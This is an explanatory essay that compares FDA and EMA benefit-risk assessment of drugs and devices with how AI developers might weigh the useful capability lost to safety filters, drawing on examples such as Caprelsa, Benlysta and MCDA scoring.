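# Drug and medical device benefit-risk assessment as a model for weighing lost AI capability

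## What is being weighed, and why look to medicine?

Medicines regulators use benefit-risk assessment to decide whether a company may sell a product that can harm people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) judge whether the product's benefits outweigh its risks under stated conditions of use, taking into account the uncertainties in both. AI companies now face a similar decision, because measures that make an AI system safer can also make it less useful. Suppose a biologist asks Claude Fable 5, a model made by the US company Anthropic, for help designing a molecule for a new medicine. An automated filter flags the question, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. The biologist, who meant no harm, gets less help than Fable 5 could have given.

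Fable 5 is a frontier AI model, which roughly means one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists four usual features of such systems: they serve many purposes, cost a great deal to develop, have "dual-use" capabilities (which can serve both useful and harmful ends), and pose risks to society at large. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. The filter in the biologist's case is a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the larger model's output.

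A classifier makes a false positive when it treats a legitimate request as dangerous, and a false negative when it misses a dangerous one. Anthropic also blocks molecular design on purpose, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, because the same request could come from a drug company or from someone building a weapon. Likewise, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. So even a filter that worked exactly as intended would block many honest biologists.

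### The forms of the loss

Capability loss is the useful work that a model would do for legitimate users without a safeguard but does not do with it. It takes several forms, which affect different people.

The simplest case is refusal, where the user loses the value of the answer, minus the value of whatever they can find elsewhere. In a fallback, as in the biologist's case, the system sends the flagged request to a less capable model, so the user loses only the difference in value between the two models' answers. That difference may be negligible for someone who wants a blood test explained and large for someone designing a drug.

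Restricted access limits who can use a model rather than which requests it will answer. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic released another model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a select group of technology companies because, as MeriTalk reported, the model could find and potentially exploit weaknesses in software. Everyone outside the group went without it, even for work unrelated to software security.

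Another kind of loss is delay, which keeps the whole model from every user, but only for a time. Delay can come from the developer or from a government that wants to examine the model first. A US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to show certain models to federal agencies before release. Earlier drafts gave the agencies 90 days, and the final text gives them at most 30. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, calling the change "a game changer" because laboratories could now take part without delaying their releases.

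A developer can often trade one form of loss for another. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and it says the alternative was to delay general release for weeks or months while it refined the filter. Biologists bore a heavy loss so that programmers, lawyers and everyone else could avoid a wait. That may well have been the right choice, but a developer who looks only at the total loss will miss who bears it.

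### Why the loss needs a rule

Decisions about how strict to make a filter have to account for lost capability. Otherwise, every tightening would be an improvement because it would stop a little more misuse, and the tightening would end only with a model that answers nothing, which is the safest model but one nobody has a reason to build.

Now suppose that any loss, however small, were enough reason to reject a safeguard. No filter separates honest from dishonest requests perfectly, so every filter hinders some honest users. Anyone who disliked a safeguard could then reject it by pointing to one biologist it had frustrated.

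Few people would defend either position outright, but it is easy to make an argument that leads to one of them. Anthropic's stated reason for the very broad filter was that misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". That is a serious reason, but on its own it would equally support a filter twice as broad. Anthropic has since narrowed the filter, so it evidently gives the loss some weight. Its announcement does not give a figure for that weight, and without some rule an outsider cannot tell whether the filter is now too broad or too narrow.

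Medicine offers one candidate, benefit-risk assessment, in which the regulator looks at the whole product in a particular use and no level of harm is disqualifying in itself. Some cancer treatments damage the heart, and Carpenter and Ezell note that a whole subfield of medicine studies this damage. Regulators approve such treatments when the cancer is the greater danger, but they would reject a hay fever remedy that did the same damage. The decision depends on what regulators call the therapeutic context, meaning how serious the condition is and how well existing treatments meet the need. The approach is attractive for AI because regulators count the harm of refusing a product as well as the harm of approving it. A regulator who refuses a good drug hurts the patients it would have helped, much as a filter that blocks a good answer hurts the person who needed it.

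The other candidate is the principle in British safety law that risks must be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The judgement starts from the individual safety measure, not from the product as a whole. Whoever creates a risk must adopt each measure that would reduce it, unless they can show that the money, time and trouble the measure takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

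The rules can give different answers about the same safeguard. A filter might block legitimate work worth slightly more than the harm it prevents, assuming both could be measured on one scale. A developer who only compared the two would drop the filter. Under ALARP, the developer would have to keep it because the lost work is not worth grossly more than the harm prevented. There is also a more basic dispute about whether lost usefulness counts as part of the ALARP sacrifice at all. If it doesn't, a developer would find it hard to justify refusing a safeguard that cost little to install but ruined the product.

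### Four terms from medicine

The medical method uses some terms that readers outside medicine may not know. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, will serve as an example. Its developers began with components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply, and Anthropic cites the drug as a case in which useful research looked dangerous.

An indication is the condition, and the group of patients, for which a regulator approves a product. High blood pressure in adults and heart failure are separate indications. Showing that a drug is worth using for one does not show that it is worth using for the other, because the benefit and the patients who bear the risk are different. Regulators therefore decide only whether a drug is good enough for a particular group of patients.

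In a clinical trial, researchers give the product to people under controlled conditions and record what happens, usually alongside a comparison group who receive something else. Carpenter and Ezell describe Phase I as a check for basic toxicity in people who do not have the disease, and Phases II and III as tests of safety and effectiveness in people who do. After approval, the regulator often requires further trials, known as Phase IV. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026) reports that getting through every stage takes about a decade and more than $1 billion on average, and that about 90% of drugs fail to do so.

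An endpoint is the outcome that researchers choose in advance to judge whether the product works. For a blood pressure drug, it might be the fall in pressure after some weeks or the number of strokes over some years. Blood pressure is quicker to measure, but patients take the drug to avoid strokes.

An adverse event is any unwelcome medical occurrence in someone who takes the product, whether or not the product caused it. Captopril and similar drugs often cause a dry cough, but people cough for many other reasons, so researchers compare patients who take the drug with patients who take a dummy pill. If 10 in 100 coughed on the drug and 2 in 100 coughed on the dummy pill, the drug would probably account for 8 of the 10 coughs. Regulators also know from long experience where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and Carpenter and Ezell point to an established set of measurements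 for how likely and severe the damage is.

AI has no settled counterpart to most of this. A general-purpose model has no single indication because people use it for many kinds of tasks. On endpoints, the AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024), a report on an expert deliberation, finds no consensus on what counts as efficacy.

### Who proposed the comparison

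Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, made the comparison with medicine at a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. He called for a federal agency that could review AI systems before release, monitor them in use and recall faulty ones. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for details, he asked for a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*.

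A month later, in his written *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) recommended an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would judge the wide release of AI systems by "balancing risks and benefits", through something like the clinical trials of new medicines. A company would submit a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough to release. Outside experts would examine it and could demand more data or further safeguards. Small research deployments would need little more than registration. Marcus also suggested the FDA's organisation chart as a starting point for a new agency, with a commissioner at the top and directors for different kinds of AI or different risks.

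Three years later the comparison reached the White House. Mythos Preview's skill at finding software weaknesses had alarmed officials, and on 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying an executive order on such models. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers would release them "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, took him to be floating a licensing system and reports that the technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back.

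They largely won. On 21 May Trump called off the signing of an order that was already voluntary, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Associated Press, *Trump killed his own AI order*, Fortune, 2026). Tech Policy Press took the view that Hassett's analogy collapsed with that decision. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June, lets developers choose whether to show the government their most cyber-capable models, and it states that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

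The idea still has support. In October 2026, Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reported a podcast interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, said AI companies should have to convince a regulator, as drug makers must convince the FDA. He called this "the very least we should have for AI".

Hassett spoke of models "proven safe", and Entrepreneur summarises Hinton's demand in similar terms. Drugs do not have to meet that standard. If the FDA approved only drugs that were completely safe, it would approve very few, and hardly any for cancer. Marcus wrote of balancing risks and benefits, which is much closer to what the FDA does. Libnanews' *AI*, a second-hand account of another interview, also attributes to Hinton the view that companies should supply evidence for comparing benefits with possible damage.

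### An agency or a method

An "FDA for AI" can mean a licensing body with the legal power to stop a release, or it can mean the way FDA reviewers reason about evidence. Most of the public argument has been about the licensing body. Carpenter and Ezell, for example, write about what they call approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

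Benefit-risk assessment and licensing can exist without each other. Congress could create a powerful licensing agency and tell it to require that risks be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), or to refuse any model above a fixed level of danger whatever its benefits. A company with no regulator could set out the benefits and risks of its own filter as a medicines agency would. Developers already have to do something like this, well or badly, each time they decide how much to block.

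Separating the licensing body from the weighing of benefits and risks also helps sort the objections. Carpenter and Ezell worry that laboratories might train models without telling anyone, and that regulators lack the access to firms that bank examiners have. These are strong objections to a licensing body, but they have little force against a developer weighing the capability lost to its own safeguard, since it knows what it has built. Carpenter and Ezell also doubt whether anyone can assign probabilities to the harms of AI, which would be as much a problem for a company's own safety team as for a federal commissioner.

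Whether the United States should license AI models is a question for legislators, and the June 2026 order left it to them. Whoever decides will still have to judge how much lost capability a given reduction in risk is worth. Medicine's method of weighing benefits and risks, more than its regulatory agency, could help answer that question.

Borrowing the method alone poses a problem, however. In medicine, the evidence that reviewers weigh exists largely because the regulator can refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell argue that testing and the veto reinforce each other, since firms run more trials, and run them more as the regulator wishes, when they cannot sell without approval. Firms seem to make less effort after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled 26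 of those commitments.

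## How does the FDA decide that benefits outweigh risks?

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA may approve a new drug only if it finds the drug safe and effective for the uses on its label. Both terms have technical meanings, and the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks when deciding whether it is safe.

### The legal standards

To show that a drug is effective, a company must supply "substantial evidence" that it does what the company claims. This was usually taken to mean two adequate and well-controlled trials, which are designed to separate the drug's effect from chance, bias and the natural course of the disease. In 1997 Congress allowed one such trial to be enough if other evidence confirmed the result.

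Any drug can hurt someone, so the FDA's guidance for drug companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), defines a safe drug as one whose benefits have been shown to outweigh its risks. Reviewers also consider any measures that would manage the risks.

A drug must be shown to be effective before the FDA weighs its benefits against its risks. A pill with no side effects would still fail if it had no proven effect. The FDA will accept smaller trials for serious rare diseases, where there are few patients to recruit, but the company still has to meet the substantial evidence standard. A company also cannot make up for weak evidence of effectiveness by showing that patients want the drug.

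The FDA is revising its advice on that threshold. In June 2026 it published a new draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which explains how companies working on any disease can rely on one rigorous trial plus confirmatory evidence. The FDA has marked the draft "Not for implementation", so it changes nothing yet. According to the notice announcing the draft, the FDA may accept somewhat more uncertainty about whether a drug works in certain critical settings, and it balances that against the risk of rejecting or delaying an effective treatment.

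Medical devices, which include implants and diagnostic tests, have their own standard in section 513(a) of the same Act. As worded in the U.S. Code, it has the FDA weigh "any probable benefit to health" from using the device against "any probable risk of injury or illness", considering the people the device is meant for and the conditions of use on its label.

The word "probable" generally rules out merely theoretical benefits and risks, according to the FDA's 2019 guidance for device makers and its own reviewers, *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval*. The FDA requires valid scientific evidence that a benefit or risk exists, but it accepts a wider range of evidence for devices than for drugs, including partly controlled studies and well-documented case histories. For some implants, the best long-term evidence comes from engineering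 tests, because a laboratory can simulate many years of wear, whereas a clinical trial usually follows patients for a much shorter time.

Neither guidance document is legally binding, and neither seems to have changed in 2025 or 2026. The FDA still listed the October 2023 drug guidance in March 2026, and in September 2026 it still listed the August 2019 device guidance as final.

### The Benefit-Risk Framework

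In 2012 Congress ordered the FDA to adopt a structured framework for weighing the benefits and risks of new drugs. It wanted the agency to be more consistent and to explain its decisions better, and it specified that the framework would not alter the criteria for approval. Reviewers use the resulting Benefit-Risk Framework to lay out a judgement they already had to make.

The framework is a table with four rows. "Analysis of condition" and "current treatment options" describe patients' situation before the new drug is available, and "benefit" and "risk and risk management" describe the drug. Each row has one column for evidence and uncertainties and another for conclusions and reasons. Reviewers write an overall conclusion below the rows.

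Suppose a company wants to sell a new pill for rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. With invented figures, a short version of the table might look like this:

| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | Causes pain and lasting joint damage. Some patients get worse much faster than others, and doctors cannot always predict who. | A serious condition that can leave people unable to work. |
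| Current treatment options | Several drugs exist. About 30 in 100 patients get little relief from any of them. | Those 30 have a real need. The other 70 have good options. |
| Benefit | Pain halved in 50 in 100 patients on the pill and 20 in 100 on a dummy pill. The trial lasted six months. | Patients would notice the difference. Nobody knows yet whether it lasts. |
| Risk and risk management | Blood tests found liver strain in 4 in 100 patients on the pill and 1 in 100 on the dummy. It cleared up when they stopped. | A serious risk, but doctors can catch it early with regular blood tests. |

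The FDA might conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks for patients whose existing drugs have failed, and that the company has not shown this for anyone else. It could then approve the pill only for those patients.

In the first row, reviewers consider how long the condition lasts, how it affects daily life, how often it kills and whether it matters for public health. For current treatments, they consider approved drugs, drugs that doctors prescribe for unapproved uses, and non-drug treatments. For example, the main alternative to a new pill might be physiotherapy.

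The benefit row covers the size of the effect and how well the trial measured something patients care about. Reviewers also look at how the effect varies among patients. A cancer drug that extends life by two months on average might give everyone about two months, or it might give most people nothing and a few people years. Reviewers then ask whether the results would hold for kinds of patients the trial included few of, such as older people with several illnesses.

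To assess risks, reviewers record how severe each harm is, how often it occurs, whether it is reversible, and how sure they are that the drug causes it. They try to anticipate how ordinary use will differ from the trial, since a busy clinic may not monitor patients as closely as researchers do. They also consider misuse and accidental exposure. For some products, including opioids and vaccines, they consider risks to people other than the patient.

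The overall conclusion has to account for matters that do not fit in any single row. A drug's harms may come in the first month and its benefits years later. The patients most likely to suffer a serious side effect may also be the ones most likely to benefit. If patients can tell early whether a drug is helping, as they often can with pain, those it does not help can stop before taking on much of the risk.

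The column for evidence and uncertainties keeps the trial findings separate from the reviewers' judgments about them. Two reviewers could agree that liver strain affected 4 in 100 patients but disagree about whether that is acceptable, and the table would show the source of their disagreement. The FDA publishes its review documents for approved drugs, so outsiders can partly follow the reasoning.

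### Therapeutic context

The first two rows of the framework make up the therapeutic context, which can determine the outcome when a drug has a serious risk. The FDA may accept more risk if patients have no other treatment, or if the drug meets a specific need that other treatments do not. It is likely to accept less if there are many safer options, or if the drug is a preventive medicine for people who may be healthy.

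Preventive medicines get stricter treatment because very few of the people who take them stand to benefit. Suppose a drug causes a serious side effect in 1 in 1,000 people. If 100,000 sick people take it and it helps half of them, it helps 50,000 people and seriously harms 100. Now suppose 100,000 healthy people take a preventive drug with the same rate of serious side effects. If 100 of them would otherwise have become ill and the drug prevents half of those illnesses, it helps 50 people and seriously harms 100.

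Alternatives matter because a new product's benefit is only what it adds to the treatments patients can already get. In one of the FDA's simplified examples from its own device decisions, a company had developed an implant that monitors patients with heart failure and cut their time in hospital by about three days. However, patients had to spend two days in hospital to have it implanted, and similar devices that needed no implantation offered a similar benefit. The FDA refused to approve the implant because a net saving of about one day did not outweigh the risk of complications from surgery.

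In another case, a company had a device for a very rare cancer that killed patients quickly. The trial suggested, with some uncertainty, that the device worked as well as the standard treatment but no better. Its side effects were milder. Neither treatment was a cure. The FDA approved the device because it gave patients with little time left a gentler option. If a third treatment had been available that was equally gentle and better understood, the device would have offered much less.

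Existing alternatives can also weigh against approving a product that seems to work. The FDA considered a permanent birth control implant that prevented pregnancy over two years with few adverse events. But doctors sometimes had trouble placing it, and in a few women it fractured, which none of the laboratory or animal tests had predicted. Women already had safe and effective ways to avoid pregnancy, so the FDA saw little reason to accept the uncertainty about the device's long-term effects and refused approval.

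The FDA notes that a device may stop being the only treatment for a condition as new treatments appear, so the agency's reasons for approving one device may not hold for a similar device a few years later.

The FDA decides about everyone who would take a drug, while a doctor and patient decide about one person. The FDA may therefore refuse a drug that some patients would gladly accept, for instance if the benefit is modest for most people, the harms are serious and irreversible, and nobody can predict who will benefit and who will be harmed. A way to identify the patients who benefit most, or evidence that a lower dose still works and is safer, would make approval more likely.

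### What the FDA weighs in a device

The FDA assesses a device's benefit by its type, its size, the probability that a patient will benefit, and how long the benefit lasts. The type might be a longer life, better function or relief from symptoms. The size is how much the patient's condition changes, usually on an agreed scale. Duration matters because a treatment that doctors must repeat every year may carry a new risk or work less well each time.

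Reviewers consider both the size of a benefit and the probability that a patient will get it. A large benefit that few patients get may justify the same risk as a small benefit that many patients get.

FDA reviewers assess a device's risks by looking at the severity, number, rate and duration of harms. A serious adverse event is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or requires treatment to prevent permanent damage. Reviewers include complications of the procedure that the device itself did not cause, such as a bad reaction to the anaesthetic. They also consider harms together, because several minor problems at once can add up to a major one.

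Diagnostic tests can do harm by giving wrong results. A false positive can lead to unnecessary treatment and its side effects, and a false negative can leave a sick person untreated.

The FDA then considers the alternatives, the uncertainty in the evidence, patients' views of the trade-off and ways to reduce the risk. It may tolerate more uncertainty about a novel device that meets an unmet need, partly because later versions may be better.

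### The implant example

The FDA uses several hypothetical devices to show how the factors combine, but warns that these examples do not predict real decisions. In the first, a company has developed an implant for patients with a severe, chronic condition for whom every other treatment has failed.

In the trial, surgeons implanted the device in every participant but switched it on in only half of them. This should separate the effect of the device from the effect of surgery, although the FDA still lists some doubt about whether it does. The researchers followed the participants for one year.

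The FDA infers from the results that a patient has a 75% chance of a substantial benefit. The chance of a harmful event after implantation is under 3%. But the operation is not routine, and the risk of dying from it is 1%, according to the medical literature. The implant normally stays in the body for life and may be hard to remove. Even when switched off, it could break, fail or cause a bad reaction, with a probability under 3%.

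If 1,000 patients had the operation, about 750 would get substantial relief and about 10 would die from the surgery. Another 240 or so would survive without a substantial benefit. If doctors could identify those patients in advance, the FDA could limit the approved use to the others, but in this example nobody knows what distinguishes them.

FDA reviewers use a worksheet of nine questions for such cases, and they can stop as soon as they conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks. For the implant, the first four answers are straightforward. There is evidence of a benefit, with medium uncertainty because some trial data are missing and nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. The risks are more than minimal, also with medium uncertainty, mainly because the company has given no information about removing the device.

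At the fifth question, the reviewer has to say whether the benefits outweigh the risks on that evidence alone, and answers "unable to conclude". For the sixth, the reviewer also considers that these patients have run out of treatments, that the relief is impressive for those who get it, and that some patients have said they would accept the risks. The answer is still "unable to conclude" because it remains unclear who will benefit.

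The seventh question is whether the FDA could reduce the risks enough to change the answer. It could limit the device to clinicians with special training, and the reviewer decides that this would be enough. The eighth question, about collecting more data after approval, and the ninth, about a narrower indication, no longer matter. The FDA concludes that it would likely approve the device.

The sequence shows which consideration decided the outcome, but not why it was enough. The FDA does not estimate how much special training would lower the 1% risk of death, or say what risk would have been acceptable. Another careful reviewer might have been satisfied at the sixth question, because the patients are very ill and have few other options. A more cautious reviewer might have gone on to the eighth question and required a longer study, because one year of follow-up is short for a device that people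 will carry for decades.

### Why there is no formula

A ratio can't fully replace this kind of judgement, because the same ratio can describe very different benefits and harms. For the implant, about 750 patients get substantial relief for every 10 who die, or 75 to 1. Another of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a blood test for women with suspicious mammograms. Those who test negative could wait a few months for further tests instead of having a biopsy straight away. In a study of 400 women, the test correctly cleared 225 who did not have cancer and missed 3 who did, which is also 75 to 1.

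The FDA would probably approve the implant. It might well refuse the test, though it would probably consult a panel of outside advisers first. The ratios are equal, but they compare different things. The implant relieves a severe illness that nothing else has helped, while the test spares women an unpleasant biopsy but delays a cancer diagnosis for a few of them. The FDA points out that the test's ratio of 75 to 1 does not reflect how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to have an unnecessary biopsy. Someone has to judge how much worse it is, and a different product would need a different judgment.

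The FDA describes its benefit-risk assessment of drugs as case-specific and says it "inevitably involves a qualitative, subjective judgment". Companies may submit numerical models that combine benefits and risks. The agency thinks these can help in complicated cases, and it will consider the results without being bound by them.

In *Advancing structured decision-making in drug regulation at the FDA and EMA* (2020), Angelis and Phillips, two decision researchers at the London School of Economics, argued that the FDA should go further than describing benefits and risks in words. They accept that a description in words is probably enough when the answer is fairly obvious. But they think people are bad at combining everything in their heads when a drug has many effects and reviewers disagree about them. They cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple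 statistical rules, in which the clinicians were more accurate in only about 5%. They also point out that parts of the FDA have already used numerical models to assess a home HIV test and removable filters that catch blood clots.

The 136 studies are weaker support than they look because they tested predictions about patients, which researchers could check against what happened. Nobody can check in that way whether relieving 75 patients is worth one death. A model could still help, because reviewers would have to state how much weight they give each effect and could then see whether different weights would change the decision. In the implant example, they would write down how much safer the surgery had to be before the answer became yes.

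## How does the EMA set out and score benefits and risks?

In the European Union, the EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) weighs a medicine's benefits against its risks. Its members come from national medicines agencies. Two national teams study the company's evidence and write assessment reports. The committee then recommends approval or refusal, and the EMA publishes the final assessment as a European Public Assessment Report. EU law requires refusal if the balance of benefits and risks is unfavourable, or if the company has not adequately shown that the medicine works. EMA official Kouroumalis (2019) notes in *Benefit/risk assessment of medicinal products* that the law counts risks to public health as well as to the patient.

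### Why the committee made its reasoning explicit

An audit in November 2004 led the committee to recognise that it needed a better method for weighing benefits and risks. It set up a working group, which found that assessment reports summarised the evidence but that assessors had no agreed way to weigh it or to explain how they had done so (EMA, *Report of the CHMP Working Group on Benefit-Risk Assessment Models and Methods*, 2007). Two assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same trial and be unable to say where their reasoning diverged.

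The group considered several numerical methods. A popular one compares the number of patients doctors must treat to help one more person with the number they must treat to harm one more. If a drug prevents one stroke for every 50 patients and causes one serious bleed for every 200, those numbers are 50 and 200. The group thought this worked for a single trial with one benefit and one harm, but could not see how it would account for several harms that differ in seriousness.

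The group recommended a structured, mainly qualitative approach. Assessors should state how important each benefit and risk is in its therapeutic context, and how the uncertainties affect the balance. The group also proposed further research on methods. The EMA put forward these proposals in March 2008 in its *Reflection paper on benefit-risk assessment methods*.

The research became the benefit-risk methodology project, which began in 2009 under Lawrence Phillips, who later joined Angelis in urging the FDA to use numerical models more. His team interviewed 55 staff at six national agencies and found that they meant different things by "benefit" and "risk". Many also confused the size of an effect with the chance of experiencing it. One assessor might call a drug high-risk because it could cause a fatal reaction in very few patients, and another because it gave half of them a rash. In autumn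 2009 the EMA changed its reports so that assessors separately describe favourable effects, unfavourable effects and the uncertainties about each.

### Eight steps for one medicine

The project also adapted a general decision-making guide called PrOACT-URL, named for its eight steps: problem, objectives, alternatives, consequences, trade-offs, uncertainty, risk tolerance and linked decisions. The benefit-risk part of the EMA's report template has followed these principles since 2011, according to *A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment* (Zafiropoulos, Pignatti and colleagues, 2025). Caprelsa (vandetanib), a drug for inoperable thyroid cancer, shows what the steps involve.

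Assessors start with the problem: what the medicine is, who would take it, how serious the disease is and what else could help. They also ask what makes the decision difficult, which for Caprelsa, as for most drugs, is a mixture of conflicting effects and uncertainty about them.

Assessors then set the objectives. The overall aim is to judge whether the drug does these patients more good than harm, and they choose the effects that will decide this. They should leave out any effect too small to change the answer, such as side effects that patients tolerate easily.

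The alternatives for Caprelsa were a 300 mg dose and a placebo (a dummy treatment). For another drug they might include two doses, a rival treatment or approval for a narrower group of patients.

In the fourth step, consequences, assessors use an effects table to record how each alternative performs on each effect. The table summarises the key favourable and unfavourable effects, with their sizes and uncertainties. The example below is slightly simplified from the EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012). Phillips's team drew it up as an illustration, using the published assessment of Caprelsa, and the committee did not use it in its decision.

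| Effect | Description | Best | Worst | Unit | Placebo | Caprelsa | Uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progression-free survival, hazard ratio | Rate at which patients' cancer grows or they die, relative to placebo | 0 | 1 | None | 1 | 0.46 | Very few patients definitely lacked a mutation in the RET gene |
| Progression-free survival, median | Time until half of patients have died or their cancer has grown | 60 | 0 | Months | 19.3 | 30.5 | As above |
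| Objective response | Patients whose tumours shrank by at least 30% | 100 | 0 | % | 13 | 45 | As above |
| Diarrhoea | Severe or life-threatening cases | 0 | 100 | % | 2.0 | 10.8 | Short follow-up for a drug that patients take for a long time; more serious heart problems could appear |
| QT-related events | Severe or life-threatening delay in the heart's electrical recovery between beats | 0 | 100 | % | 1.0 | 13.4 | As above |
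| Infections | Severe or life-threatening cases | 0 | 100 | % | 36.4 | 49.8 | As above |

The description column defines each effect, so that readers know, for example, whether the researchers counted mild cases of diarrhoea or only those that needed a hospital stay. The "best" and "worst" columns give the range of results that assessors think realistic, because a change of 3 points means more on a 10-point scale than on a 100-point scale. The unit column shows whether a result is in months, percentages or something else. The next two columns give the results for placebo and drug side by side, and the last one lists the remaining uncertainties. For Caprelsa, assessors were unsure how well the drug works in patients without the RET mutation, which drives many of these cancers.

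Assessors then use the table to weigh the benefits against the harms. Of every 100 patients, about 32 more would see their tumours shrink on Caprelsa than on placebo, and the typical patient would go about 11 months longer before the cancer grew. About 9 more in every 100 would have severe diarrhoea, 12 more a serious QT-related event and 13 more a severe infection. The assessors have to judge whether the benefits are worth these harms, because the table does not include that judgement.

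The assessors then consider uncertainty. The trial was short, so the heart problems may be worse than the table shows, and this makes the balance less favourable than it would be on the figures alone.

Under risk tolerance, assessors judge how much risk is acceptable in this therapeutic context. Francesco Pignatti, then the EMA's head of oncology, said the risk tolerance for Caprelsa showed in its approval for only a limited set of patients, according to *International Group Finds Harmony In Benefit-Risk Assessment Framework* in the trade publication Pink Sheet.

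In the last step, linked decisions, assessors check for consistency. They would compare Caprelsa with other cancer drugs that strain the heart and ask whether approving it would make the next such drug harder to refuse.

### Turning the effects into a score

An effects table leaves readers to combine the rows in their heads. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) does it with arithmetic. Assessors score each option on each effect, weight the effects and add up the result:

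V = Σ w(i) × v(i)

Here v(i) is the option's score on effect i, from 0 for the worst result on the scale to 100 for the best, and w(i) is the weight of that effect. The weights add up to 1, and V is the option's total score. An option scores 100 on a harm when that harm is absent, so a placebo usually scores very well on safety.

Take an invented painkiller with one benefit and two harms:

| Effect | Weight | Drug's score | Placebo's score | Drug's weighted score | Placebo's weighted score |
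|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Freedom from infection | 0.3 | 40 | 100 | 12 | 30 |
| Freedom from liver damage | 0.2 | 50 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 62 | 60 |

The drug wins narrowly. If a more cautious assessor cuts the weight on pain relief to 0.4 and scales up the other two in proportion, to 0.36 and 0.24, the drug's total falls to 58.4 and the placebo's rises to 68, even though the trial results are the same. The two options tie when pain relief has a weight of about 0.48, so lowering the original weight by just over 0.02 would reverse the decision.

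Assessors use judgement in setting the scores as well as the weights. The EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 3 report* (2011) gives an example for cancers that a fictional arthritis drug might cause. The drug would score 100 if no patients developed cancer, 50 if 0.5% did, 20 if 1% did and zero if 2% did. The score falls as much between 0% and 0.5% as between 0.5% and 2% because these assessors judged the two increases equally serious.

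Assessors set the weights with a procedure called swing weighting. They compare two effects at a time and ask how big the difference is between the worst and best results on each scale, and how much they care about that difference. A weight therefore depends on the range as well as on the kind of effect. If the death rate varied only between 0 and 0.001% across the options, while the share of patients free of pain varied between 10% and 70%, assessors could sensibly give pain the larger weight without implying that pain is worse than death.

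Assessors can also check the weights against each other. If they give three effects weights of 100, 70 and 30, they should agree that full improvement on the last two together is worth as much as full improvement on the first. Phillips's team found that people often lowered their weights after this check because they had initially tended to treat everything as important.

### The field tests

Between October 2010 and February 2011, the team tried the method at the national agencies of France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany and Spain. Each agency chose a drug that the CHMP was reviewing. Four to six people who knew the drug, including clinical assessors, met for a day with a facilitator and built a model on a shared screen. The workshops ran alongside the official assessments and did not affect them.

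The 2011 report omits the drugs' names because the details were still confidential, but the EMA's 2012 report shows charts for Caprelsa and three of the others: Vyndaqel, for a rare inherited disease that damages the nerves; RoActemra, for a severe form of childhood arthritis; and Benlysta, for lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues.

Much of the effort went into working out what the evidence was, because the official reports never set out the main effects of each option in one place and often did not define them. For two of the drugs, the team had to search the web to find out exactly what three of the benefits measured.

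All five groups finished a model within the day. One group's drug, for a rare disease and tested in a single small trial, had the largest lead over placebo of the five. When the group replaced the average results with the pessimistic ends of their statistical ranges, the lead shrank to 5 points. Adding less than 5 points (out of 100) to the weight on infections could then have tipped the balance towards placebo.

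Nineteen participants answered the same 20 questions before and after the workshop, first about their agency's usual process and then about the modelling. The average answer rose by 1.12 points on a seven-point scale, with gains on every question. The largest gain, 2.95 points, was for how easily they could test the effect of different perspectives on the result.

These ratings show that assessors found the exercise useful, but are weak evidence that it improves decisions. Participants gave their second set of answers at the end of a day with the people promoting the method. The agencies had also chosen the drugs partly because they seemed suitable for modelling. Phillips's team acknowledged that it was too early to say when a model would generally be worth the effort.

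### How a model helped to settle a disagreement

The best-documented case, described by Angelis and Phillips, is Benlysta (belimumab), the first new drug for lupus in 56 years. In early 2011 the regulators preparing a report on it agreed that its benefits were modest but disagreed about its safety. With Phillips's team as facilitators, five of them spent a day building a model that compared a 10 mg dose, a 1 mg dose and a placebo on six favourable and three unfavourable effects.

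The 1 mg dose scored highest with 42 points, followed by the placebo with 40 and the 10 mg dose with 38. Small changes to the weights could make any of the three rank first. A little more weight on allergic reactions favoured the placebo, and a little less on "potential serious adverse events" favoured the 10 mg dose.

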